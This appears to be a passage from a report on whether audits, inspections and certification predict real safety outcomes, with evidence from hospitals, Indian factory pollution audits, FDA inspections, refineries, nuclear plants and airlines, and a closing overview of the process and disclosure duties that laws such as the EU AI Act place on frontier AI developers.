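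Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, but their data are less conclusive. Mortality among medical patients was 0.4 percentage points lower at accredited hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8). That gap would have been significant at the usual threshold, but the researchers set a stricter one because they were testing several outcomes. If the gap is real, it amounts to four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. However, accredited hospitals were also larger and more often urban, and the statistical adjustments may not have removed every effect of those differences.

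All the hospitals in the study had inspections of some kind, so the study could not test whether hospitals would be just as safe without them. Even if the true gap is zero, that would mean only that private accreditation is no better for survival than a yearly state inspection.

In Mexico, accreditation may have been linked to worse results. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) analysed public hospitals from 2000 to 2017. After accreditation, Ministry of Health hospitals had 1.28 more deaths per 1,000 discharges than the researchers' model predicted. Accredited hospitals may have started receiving sicker patients, though the researchers doubt this explains the whole difference. One measure of bloodstream infections improved.

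Officials in the Mexican scheme also had a reason to want hospitals to pass regardless of their condition, because only accredited hospitals could treat patients under a public insurance scheme and receive its funding. Earlier interviews suggested that some hospitals had met the criteria by sharing equipment or staff. An inspector could therefore have seen a working machine that was moved to another hospital the following week.

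### Better care during inspection week

The Joint Commission's inspectors visit hospitals unannounced every 18 to 36 months. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller describes a 2017 study by Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague that used these visits as a natural experiment. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and compared about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after.

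Of patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. At major teaching hospitals, the difference was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). Hospitals did not admit fewer patients or noticeably healthier ones during inspections, so a change in care is the most likely explanation. The benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

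The researchers think staff were more alert because someone was watching. The effect didn't seem to come from the specific things inspectors check. If extra hand-washing had saved the lives, for example, one might expect infections caught in hospital to fall, but they didn't. Staff may have been quicker to notice a patient getting worse, which is hard to put on a checklist.

This suggests that inspection can save lives without making lasting improvements to the hospital's procedures. It also suggests that inspectors see better care than patients normally get, even when the inspection is unannounced. Because the improvement was larger at teaching hospitals, a visit may also distort comparisons between hospitals.

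### What the more effective programmes have in common

| Programme | Who checked | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random safety inspections, California | Government | 9% fewer injuries | At least five years |
| Air pollution inspections, US | Government | 15% lower emissions | Four years |
| OHSAS 18001, US | Certification bodies | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses | |
| Certified safety systems, Denmark | Certification bodies | No further fall in severe accidents | |
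| Responsible Care before 2005 | The firms themselves | Emissions fell no faster, but fewer serious accidents | |
| Joint Commission visits | Private inspectors | 1.5% lower risk of death | About a week |

Government inspectors who can impose fines have the best record of reducing accidents. They can also order a firm to fix a particular hazard, which may explain why the effect lasts. A guard fitted to a saw keeps working after the inspector leaves, whereas a nurse's extra alertness may fade within days. In Ontario's newer programme, the benefit for the first firms to join was largest in the fourth year, perhaps because firms were adding safety measures each year.

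The evidence on outside checks without government penalties is weaker. Adding certifiers to Responsible Care had no measurable effect on accidents, and the two main studies of OHSAS 18001 have conflicting results. Responsible Care seems to have reduced serious accidents when firms were still grading themselves, so outside checks aren't always necessary. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from well-informed outsiders. They pointed to US nuclear power, where an industry body reviewed plants and a government regulator could shut them down.

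Most of the clear effects involve harms that are common and easy to count, such as workplace injuries and emissions. Firms may manage these better because they can see whether their efforts are working. But researchers also need fewer firms to detect an effect on a common harm, so programmes aimed at rare accidents could work equally well without studies detecting it. There are too few studies, and they differ in too many ways, to show that any one of these features alone explains the results.

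### Studies that nobody publishes

Published studies may overstate the benefit of safety programmes because journals and researchers prefer clear results. Suppose a programme reduces injuries by 3%, and many teams study it with a standard error of five percentage points. About 9% of the studies will, by luck, find a statistically significant reduction. If journals publish only those, the average published reduction will be about 12%, four times the real one.

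Research on hospital accreditation is lopsided enough to raise this concern. Pellegrini (2019), responding to Lam's study, counted 170 published articles with statistical analysis. Of these, 79% favoured accreditation or certification and 2% were negative. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit, five reported no benefit and none reported overall harm. The Mexican study appeared later.

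Missing studies alone can't easily explain the 135 positive studies Pellegrini counted. If accreditation did nothing, about 2.5% of sound studies would find a significant benefit by chance, so it would take about 5,400 studies to produce 135 positive ones. Poor comparisons are a more plausible problem because they can bias every study in the same direction. Good hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation, and many studies measured the procedures that accreditors check instead of what happened to patients. Pellegrini argued that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to accreditors, but a hospital can improve on those measures without improving patient survival.

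## What makes an audit informative

Only some of the audit results in these studies tracked safety outcomes. This may be partly because of differences in how the audits were run, including who paid the auditor, whether the firm knew the date of the visit, who did the checking and how the findings were scored. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how factories got their auditors.

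### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Normally each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

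*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings most closely matched the engineers' also earned more.

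The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

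A pass from these auditors was almost no evidence that a plant met the particulate limit. The auditors passed 93% of plants, but by the engineers' measurements only 41% met the limit. Even if all of those plants had passed, they would have made up only 44% of the passes (41 out of 93). A pass should therefore have raised the regulator's estimate of the chance that a plant met the limit from 41% to 44% at most.

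The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator cut off the plant's power or threatened to close it in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

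The size of the drop is uncertain. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. They also tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

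The Gujarat auditors measured pollution, so a second team could check their readings by measuring it again. An audit of procedures is harder to check this way. If a bakery's staff have invented the fridge temperatures in their log, a second auditor who reads the same log will agree with the first. To check the audit usefully, someone would have to arrive unannounced and put a thermometer in the fridge.

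### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can also miss fraud without falsifying anything. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that surgeons gave to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, approved the company's quality system under European rules. But PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that staff hid the evidence from TÜV. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

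Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV and argued that the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent.

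As the European court read the rules, a certifier could meet all the normal requirements and still have little chance of catching a manufacturer that bought the wrong silicone and hid it before visits. Paying TÜV from a central fund might not have changed that. A surprise visit, a check of the invoices or a laboratory test of one implant would have been much more likely to reveal the wrong silicone. European law now requires certifiers to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

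### Advance notice

The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning but has given foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). A factory can use that time to hide its problems or to fix them, which helps patients if the repairs last. The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, explains that investigators need the right records and staff available, and that foreign trips involve visas, travel and arranging site access.

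In its fiscal 2022 spending bill, Congress told the FDA to try unannounced inspections in India and China, RAPS reports. *Preannounced Regulatory Inspections* (2025), a working paper by Wright, Gray, Ball and Noh, compares Indian plants' grades from announced inspections before the trial with the same plants' grades from unannounced inspections during it. Ball told the Senate that the odds of the worst grade were nearly 250% higher without notice.

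That means the odds of getting the worst grade were about 3.5 times as high without notice. For example, if 10% of plants got that grade with notice, about 28% would get it without.

Comparing each plant with itself removes fixed differences between plants, but not changes over time. The worst grade had already become more common before the trial began. If the FDA chose plants for the trial because of new worries about them, or if investigators had become stricter generally, some of the increase would have happened even with notice. The FDA could settle this by randomly choosing which plants to notify in advance.

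More bad grades also don't necessarily make the grades more informative. An investigator who failed every plant would catch every bad one, but the grades wouldn't distinguish them from good ones. Advance notice makes grades least informative when bad plants hide a larger share of their faults than good plants do. Suppose a good plant has four faults on an ordinary day and a bad plant has 12. If notice lets each plant hide half its faults, an investigator will find two at the good plant and six at the bad one, and can still tell which is worse. If each plant hides all but two, the investigator will find the same number at both and can't tell which is worse.

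A stronger test would be whether grades from surprise visits predict later harm better than grades from announced ones. Ball's team found more serious adverse events at Indian plants with announced inspections than at similar American plants with unannounced ones. But the plants were also in different countries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of advance notice.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign factories that make food and medical products for Americans. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign firms often had weeks to prepare. It also planned to clarify that investigators must refuse hotels and transport from the firms they inspect. The agency made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal 2026 than in the previous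 year, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

Unannounced inspections may not be enough if investigators depend on the factory's interpreters. A witness from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that this reliance raised "serious concerns" about accuracy, RAPS reports. The FDA has also been trying out independent interpreters.

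### The inspector's day

Inspection results can also depend on the inspector's schedule. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day, so a kitchen inspected fifth would get about 12% fewer citations than if it had been first. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit was likely to make them finish late.

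Fatigue is a plausible reason, because finding violations takes effort. An inspector has to walk through the premises, take temperatures, question staff, remember the rules and write everything down. The pattern would also appear if inspectors left the cleaner kitchens until later, but Ibanez and Toffel rejected that explanation after further analysis.

Each extra violation an inspector found at one business also raised the number cited at the next, unrelated business by about 1.5%, so an inspector who had just found ten violations would cite about 13% more than one who had just found two. Inspectors became stricter after visiting a business that had got worse since its last inspection, but not more lenient after visiting one that had improved.

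These effects are small compared with the differences between individual inspectors, such as the 23-point gap between the strictest and most generous in Tennessee. But they are large enough to change the grade of a business that is already near a cutoff.

Auditors' training and familiarity with a site also seem to affect what they report. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when they had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. The payment finding is consistent with the Gujarat results.

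The link with repeat visits is harder to interpret because a factory that fixes its faults after one audit should have fewer violations at the next. However, the study of medical device plants measured later recalls instead of violations and also found that grades became less informative when the same investigator returned.

### How a score can hide a hazard

Even accurate findings can produce a poor score if the form adds up serious and trivial faults, as Tennessee's restaurant inspection form did.

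Suppose that a restaurant's total deduction has two parts. Points for critical faults, such as warm chicken, vary between restaurants with a standard deviation of 3. Points for minor faults, such as cracked floor tiles, have a standard deviation of 9, perhaps because the form lists many more of them. If the two parts are unrelated, the correlation between the total and the critical part is:

3 ÷ √(3² + 9²) ≈ 0.32

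If the critical points have a correlation of 0.5 with later illness and the minor points have none, the total score has a correlation with illness of only 0.5 × 0.32, or about 0.16. Adding the two kinds of points together loses most of the predictive information that the inspector recorded.

Minor faults are sometimes worth counting, because a manager who ignores cracked tiles may also ignore a broken fridge. The designers of an inspection form could check which items predicted past outbreaks or failed samples, and weight each item accordingly. If they have too little data for that, they can report critical faults separately, or rule that a business with a serious critical fault can't get a top grade.

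Reducing a measurement to pass or fail also loses information. In Gujarat, most of the reduction in pollution under the new system came from very dirty plants that became less dirty but still broke the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could easily have been chance, so a regulator who counted only passes would have concluded that the reform hadn't reduced pollution. A pass mark also gives auditors a target, which is why so many of the false readings were just below it.

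### What the reforms cost

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. The cost includes extra monitoring and some of the plants' spending on pollution control. The researchers warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, especially about the value of cleaner air and water. They raised the money for the central fund themselves, but a permanent system would need another source, such as a compulsory fee from every plant, and plants that now buy cheap audits would probably object.

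Unannounced inspections abroad take up investigators' time, and the FDA is short of investigators. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the agency carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2019, partly because it had fewer investigators available. Investigators left partly because of frequent travel and heavy workloads. The shortage extends to food inspections. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that the FDA's inspections of foreign food plants had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic.

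Fewer inspections may still be worthwhile if each one reveals more. In the earlier example, 100 announced visits would find ten plants that deserved the worst grade. If surprise visits took so much longer that the FDA could make only 60, it would still find about 17 such plants. But the other 40 plants would lose whatever benefit an inspection brings.

Changing the order of an inspector's visits costs almost nothing. A health department could send inspectors to the riskiest kitchens first thing in the morning and avoid booking visits likely to run late. Rotating auditors is more expensive because each new auditor has to learn how the site works. For complicated firms, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, which would allow time to understand the business. The firm still couldn't dismiss the auditor for a bad report.

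### Do people tell strict auditors less?

Some people in industry worry that strict auditors will learn less because staff will stop talking to them. Much of what an auditor needs to know is not in any record. A technician may have noticed that a seal sometimes fails, or an engineer may have doubts about a design. They are more likely to say so to someone who seems to be there to help than to someone who may shut the plant. Field staff described this problem when they told Provan that they reported only what they couldn't hide.

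The Gujarat experiment provides only limited evidence that plants will cooperate with stricter audits. Plants under the stricter system were about as likely to submit their audits as the others. In each year 70% did so, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. But the audits were compulsory, and the auditors could measure waste water without the staff's help. Where certification is voluntary, a firm that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a more lenient one or drop the certificate.

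The objection is therefore weakest for hazards an auditor can measure and strongest for those only the staff know about. One solution is to collect the two kinds of information separately. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly, but it still carries out ordinary inspections. A factory could do something similar, but staff would trust the programme only if auditors couldn't use the reports against them. The reports would then not improve the factory's audit score.

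## Does the link hold for rare disasters?

The evidence so far may not apply to disasters that few firms ever have, because nearly all of it concerns failures common enough to count, such as recalls, contaminated chicken and workplace injuries. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's work within weeks by measuring the same chimney again. Nobody can check an audit of explosion risk that way, because most refineries never have a major explosion, whether they are well run or not.

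### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that plants of a certain type each have a probability p of a major explosion in any year, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n plant-years without an explosion is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

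(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

If 30 plants each run for ten years without an explosion, they have 300 clean plant-years, and the upper limit on the risk is 3/300, or 1% a year. A plant with that risk has about a one-in-three chance of an explosion over 40 years. The same record is also compatible with a risk of one in 100,000 a year. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year, the industry would need 30,000 clean plant-years, such as 1,000 plants running for 30 years.

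A single plant's record is even less informative. Suppose that half of all plants are good, with a yearly explosion risk of one in 10,000, and half are bad, with a risk of one in 100. Over ten years, 99.9% of the good plants and 90% of the bad ones will have no explosion, so about 47% of the plants with a clean record will be bad.

The rarity of disasters also makes it hard to test whether audits or certificates predict them. If uncertified plants had one explosion per 1,000 plant-years and certified plants had half that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 plant-years in each group, with about 70 explosions in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

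### Texas City and the wrong kind of accident

Because disasters are too rare to count, many firms count smaller accidents instead, as BP did at its US refineries. On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent review, which former Secretary of State James Baker led.

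The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety, in the oil industry's sense, means preventing the leaks, corrosion and excess pressure that can lead to fires and explosions. Before the disaster, BP had measured process safety mainly by injury rates, and it mistakenly took their improvement as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of an explosion.

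In an invented example, a refinery has 40 injuries a year, 38 from slips, falls and vehicles and two from leaks. Managers fit handrails and teach careful driving, which cuts the 38 injuries to 19. Meanwhile, they neglect the pipes, and injuries from leaks double to four. Total injuries fall by more than 40%, from 40 to 23, while the danger of an explosion grows.

Texas City therefore shows the danger of relying on a badly chosen outcome measure. Some of the better warning signs were about process compliance. The Baker Panel found that BP's management system did not ensure that refineries complied on time with the company's own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices. BP also tracked some figures relevant to explosions but apparently did not understand or accept what they meant.

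BP's audits were a poor way to find such problems. They concentrated on compliance and on checking that the required management systems were in place. The panel was also concerned about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work, BP's reliance on its own staff as auditors, and the limited review of the findings.

However, the panel reviewed BP's five US refineries after the disaster, and it found significant problems at all of them. A prediction based on those findings would have flagged all five, but only one exploded in 2005. The panel also suspected that other companies had similar weaknesses. If so, many refineries with such weaknesses had no disaster.

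In January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Accident investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the plug in place. The US aviation regulator then audited Boeing's production and found multiple breaches of manufacturing requirements. The missing bolts show that a lapse in a factory can endanger a flight, but the audit started from a known failure, as did the investigations of the peanut and cantaloupe outbreaks.

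### Deepwater Horizon and the limits of near misses

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. According to the National Academies, many observers had assumed until then that US offshore safety rules were working well. Weeks before the explosion, President Obama had said that new technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer.

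The rules mostly dealt with risk factors one at a time. But companies were drilling in deeper water and at higher pressures, and their rigs had become more complex and less alike, so more of the danger came from how people and equipment interacted on a particular rig. The National Academies committee thought this weakness in the rules was apparent in principle before the disaster but had not yet shown up in the incident data.

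Critics also blamed the rules for a "compliance mind-set", in which operators focused on a checklist of narrow requirements. The government responded with a broader process rule that required each operator to run a safety management system. Regulators had proposed a version of the rule in 2006 and finished it about six months after the explosion.

Near misses should be a better guide to disasters than slips and falls are, because near misses can involve the same equipment as disasters. Suppose a blowout happens only if three barriers fail together, and each barrier fails in one of every ten tests. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. Engineers can estimate each barrier's failure rate from about a hundred tests, without waiting for a blowout.

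The calculation greatly underestimates the risk if the barriers share a weakness. If poor maintenance disables all three at once in one case out of 100, the risk is at least ten times higher than calculated, even though each barrier fails in only one test out of ten. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for disasters in which small failures combine in unexpected ways. In his account, complex systems have small failures all the time, and safety devices and skilled operators usually contain them. Counting the small failures may not reveal which combination will defeat the safety devices.

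The National Academies therefore recommended that regulators and industry collect data on near misses and use it to monitor risk. But the committee warned that such data may not be related closely enough to major accidents to support enforceable targets. Targets could also discourage reporting. The Baker Panel thought BP's system was already likely to miss some incidents and near misses.

### Violations at nuclear plants

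US nuclear regulators have a great deal of process data and very few accidents to compare it with. GAO reported that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, or about 2,000 a year. The NRC also reports "abnormal occurrences" to Congress, which are events it considers significant for public health or safety. Its report for April to June 1989 lists only one at a licensed nuclear power plant. At that pace, there would be about one abnormal occurrence for every 500 violations.

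That one occurrence involved significant deficiencies in management controls at the Surry plant in Virginia. If the outcome measure includes bad management, violations may be linked to abnormal occurrences partly because both can be signs of it.

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used data from more than 1,000 inspections to study violations and abnormal occurrences. Its models accounted for violations that inspectors missed and those that persisted from one inspection to the next, and estimated how much inspectors differed in their ability to detect violations.

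These adjustments matter because a plant's record depends on its inspector. Suppose that inspectors record ten violations at each of two plants. If the first inspector finds half of all violations and the second finds a fifth, the first plant has 20 and the second has 50. The second plant has 40 violations that nobody knows to fix, compared with ten at the first. Feinstein therefore looked at how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences. But most abnormal occurrences are far less serious than a meltdown, so even a strong relationship would not show whether violations predict the worst accidents.

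GAO also argued that the commission let violations continue so long that accidents sometimes forced companies to shut their own plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clear Rules for Closing Nuclear Plants Urged*. Some violations may therefore have been real warnings, but these examples again all ended in accidents.

### Audited airlines

Airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year, so researchers can study rare accidents more easily in aviation than in most industries. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs a safety audit called IOSA, whose manual contains 916 standards, and keeps a registry of airlines that have passed. In 2025, airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55, according to IATA (2026). IATA (2023) reported a similar gap since 2005, with rates of 1.40 and 3.49.

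The accident rates can't show that the audit improves safety, although an IATA fact sheet describes it as "demonstrated to improve safety performance". This is because registered and unregistered airlines differ in other ways. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) notes that unregistered airlines mainly fly turboprops, while registered ones mostly fly jets. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03.

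We can use IATA's flight figures to estimate an upper limit on how much this difference could matter. If unregistered airlines had made every turboprop flight in 2025, and the audit had no effect, they would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered airlines about 1.0, which is nearly the whole gap. Registered airlines do fly some turboprops, so aircraft type must explain less than this, but it could still explain a lot.

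Results for IATA's own members allow a fairer comparison, since members must stay on the registry and IATA publishes their rates by aircraft type. These are averages for 2021–2025:

| Rate per million flights | IATA members | All airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Jet accidents | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Turboprop accidents | 1.16 | 3.70 |
| Jet fatality risk | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Turboprop fatality risk | 0.17 | 0.77 |

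Fatality risk weights each crash by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and one that kills half counts as 0.5. This keeps a few crashes of large aircraft from dominating the figures. In 2025, two crashes caused more than 77% of deaths on board.

Members did better with both types of aircraft, so aircraft type doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap with non-members must be wider than the table shows, because the figures for all airlines include members. But members may also use better airports or have stricter national regulators. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 0.16 for airlines in North Asia, and airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents worldwide. A better test would compare airlines that fly the same aircraft in the same region, before and after some of them joined the registry.

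Most of these accidents were also not disasters. Only eight of the 51 in 2025 were fatal, and tail strikes and ground damage were among the most common types. Comparisons of fatal accidents vary widely from year to year. Unregistered airlines had a fatality risk of 0.00 in 2024, when the figure for all airlines was 0.06, and a risk of 0.45 in 2025. Audited airlines therefore looked more dangerous in the first year and much safer in the second. The five-year averages are more reliable, but they depend on only about six fatal accidents a year.

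### Why nobody knows whether software standards work

Aircraft makers also have to show that their software is safe, and they usually do so by following a standard called DO-178C. For example, developers must review the software's requirements and test the code to a specified extent. None of the steps the standard requires directly measures how much the software contributes to safety. The US aviation regulator accepts compliance with the standard as one way to show that software meets its rules.

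In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence on whether software safety standards work. They argue that relying on an untested standard is an experiment, since people find out only later whether the software is safe. If nobody plans what data to collect, the experiment probably won't show clearly whether the standard works.

Accident records can't easily show whether the link holds for rare disasters, because confirming a very low failure rate takes so many hours of operation. Suppose a system should fail dangerously less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, airlines would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this with 95% confidence from experience alone. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

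Defects are more common than crashes, but companies may not want to release their defect records, because competitors could copy their methods or people could use the records in lawsuits. Companies also count defects differently. One may record every defect, while another records only those found after the first round of testing.

Graydon and Holloway argue that careful developers may be the reason aviation software both conforms to standards and has an excellent safety record, though some people credit the standards for that record. At a workshop they held on the problem in 2014, several participants thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software even without a standard. A standard that worked for older, simpler systems may also be less effective for more complex or autonomous ones.

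People also disagree about what it means for a standard to "work". It might limit the uncertainty about whether software is safe, catch known types of mistake, or keep incompetent developers out of the industry. It might also give certifiers the power to insist on a safer design, which could prevent accidents even if the standard's written requirements had little effect by themselves.

Software can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be unsafe, for example by giving pilots a confusing error message. DO-178C mainly covers whether software meets its requirements and leaves the safety analysis of the whole aircraft to other standards. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that mistakes in the requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in implementing them.

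Researchers could still test parts of a standard. They could put known defects into a program and count how many the reviewers find, or ask several assessors to interpret the same requirement. If the assessors disagreed widely, the standard would have a problem, but agreement wouldn't prove that the standard prevents accidents. A technique's value may also depend on which others a developer uses with it.

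### Weakest where it is most needed

Regulators have the most reason to rely on process rules where results are hardest to observe, as they are for rare disasters. The National Academies committee thought that requiring firms to manage their own risks could be worthwhile, even without proof of a benefit, where the dangers are complex and specific to each site.

Punishing firms after a disaster is not an adequate substitute. Managers may expect to have left before anything goes wrong, and some firms could not pay for all the damage. In some industries, including nuclear power, the law may also cap what a firm owes.

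A regulator can also have good reason to act without statistical proof. Suppose an explosion costs $2 billion and a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance of one each year. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so a rule that halves the risk is worth $1 million a year per plant. But as in the earlier example, proving that the rule halves the risk could take about 70 explosions, which would cost $140 billion. If engineers had good reasons to expect the rule to work, and it cost much less than $1 million a year per plant, the regulator would have little reason to wait for that proof.

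But people could use the same argument to defend almost any plausible procedure. If a food plant adopts a useless cleaning step, laboratory tests may soon show that its chicken is no cleaner. A useless step against explosions could stay in use for decades, because nobody would expect an explosion in that time even without it. It would also take money and attention away from better precautions.

Even a useful rule may change less than regulators expect, because many firms already have a safety management system before the law requires one, and the rule helps them only if they improve it. The committee gave the example of a British offshore company that had needed a similar system at home for years before the United States required one. It also warned that these rules are likely to disappoint if the regulator can't enforce them or firms can't carry them out.

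Regulators can get better evidence without waiting for disasters by testing the equipment meant to prevent them. An inspector can't measure how often a refinery explodes, but can trigger an emergency shutdown device and see whether it works. If the device fails in three of 50 tests, the refinery has a problem, however complete its maintenance records are. If it works in all 50, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, and the tests don't show whether it would fail at the same moment as the alarms.

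## What frontier AI developers are held to

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The disasters regulators fear most from them are too rare to count, as with refineries, so governments mainly regulate how the companies work. As of December 2026, nearly all their specific duties are process duties, such as assessing a risk and following a plan, or disclosure duties, such as publishing the plan and reporting incidents.

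| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Process | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since 2 August | Test models, reduce risks, prevent theft | Reports to the regulator on models and serious incidents | No fixed limit on harm |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Follow the developer's own safety framework | Framework, model reports, incidents | None |
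| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar, with faster incident reports | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly starts 1 January 2027 | Similar, plus an independent audit from 2028 | Similar to California | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Controls, internal checks, outside auditor, board committee | Roadmap for controls | Models should not hack other systems |

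### Europe's version of HACCP

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

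A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter is management-based regulation, much like the HACCP rules for meat plants. A developer that signs must write a safety framework and consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model against them, and goes ahead only if the model meets them. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

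The meat plant in the earlier example chose its own cooking temperature, but it could draw on long experience of how heat kills bacteria. An AI developer has far less evidence for deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

### Three state laws

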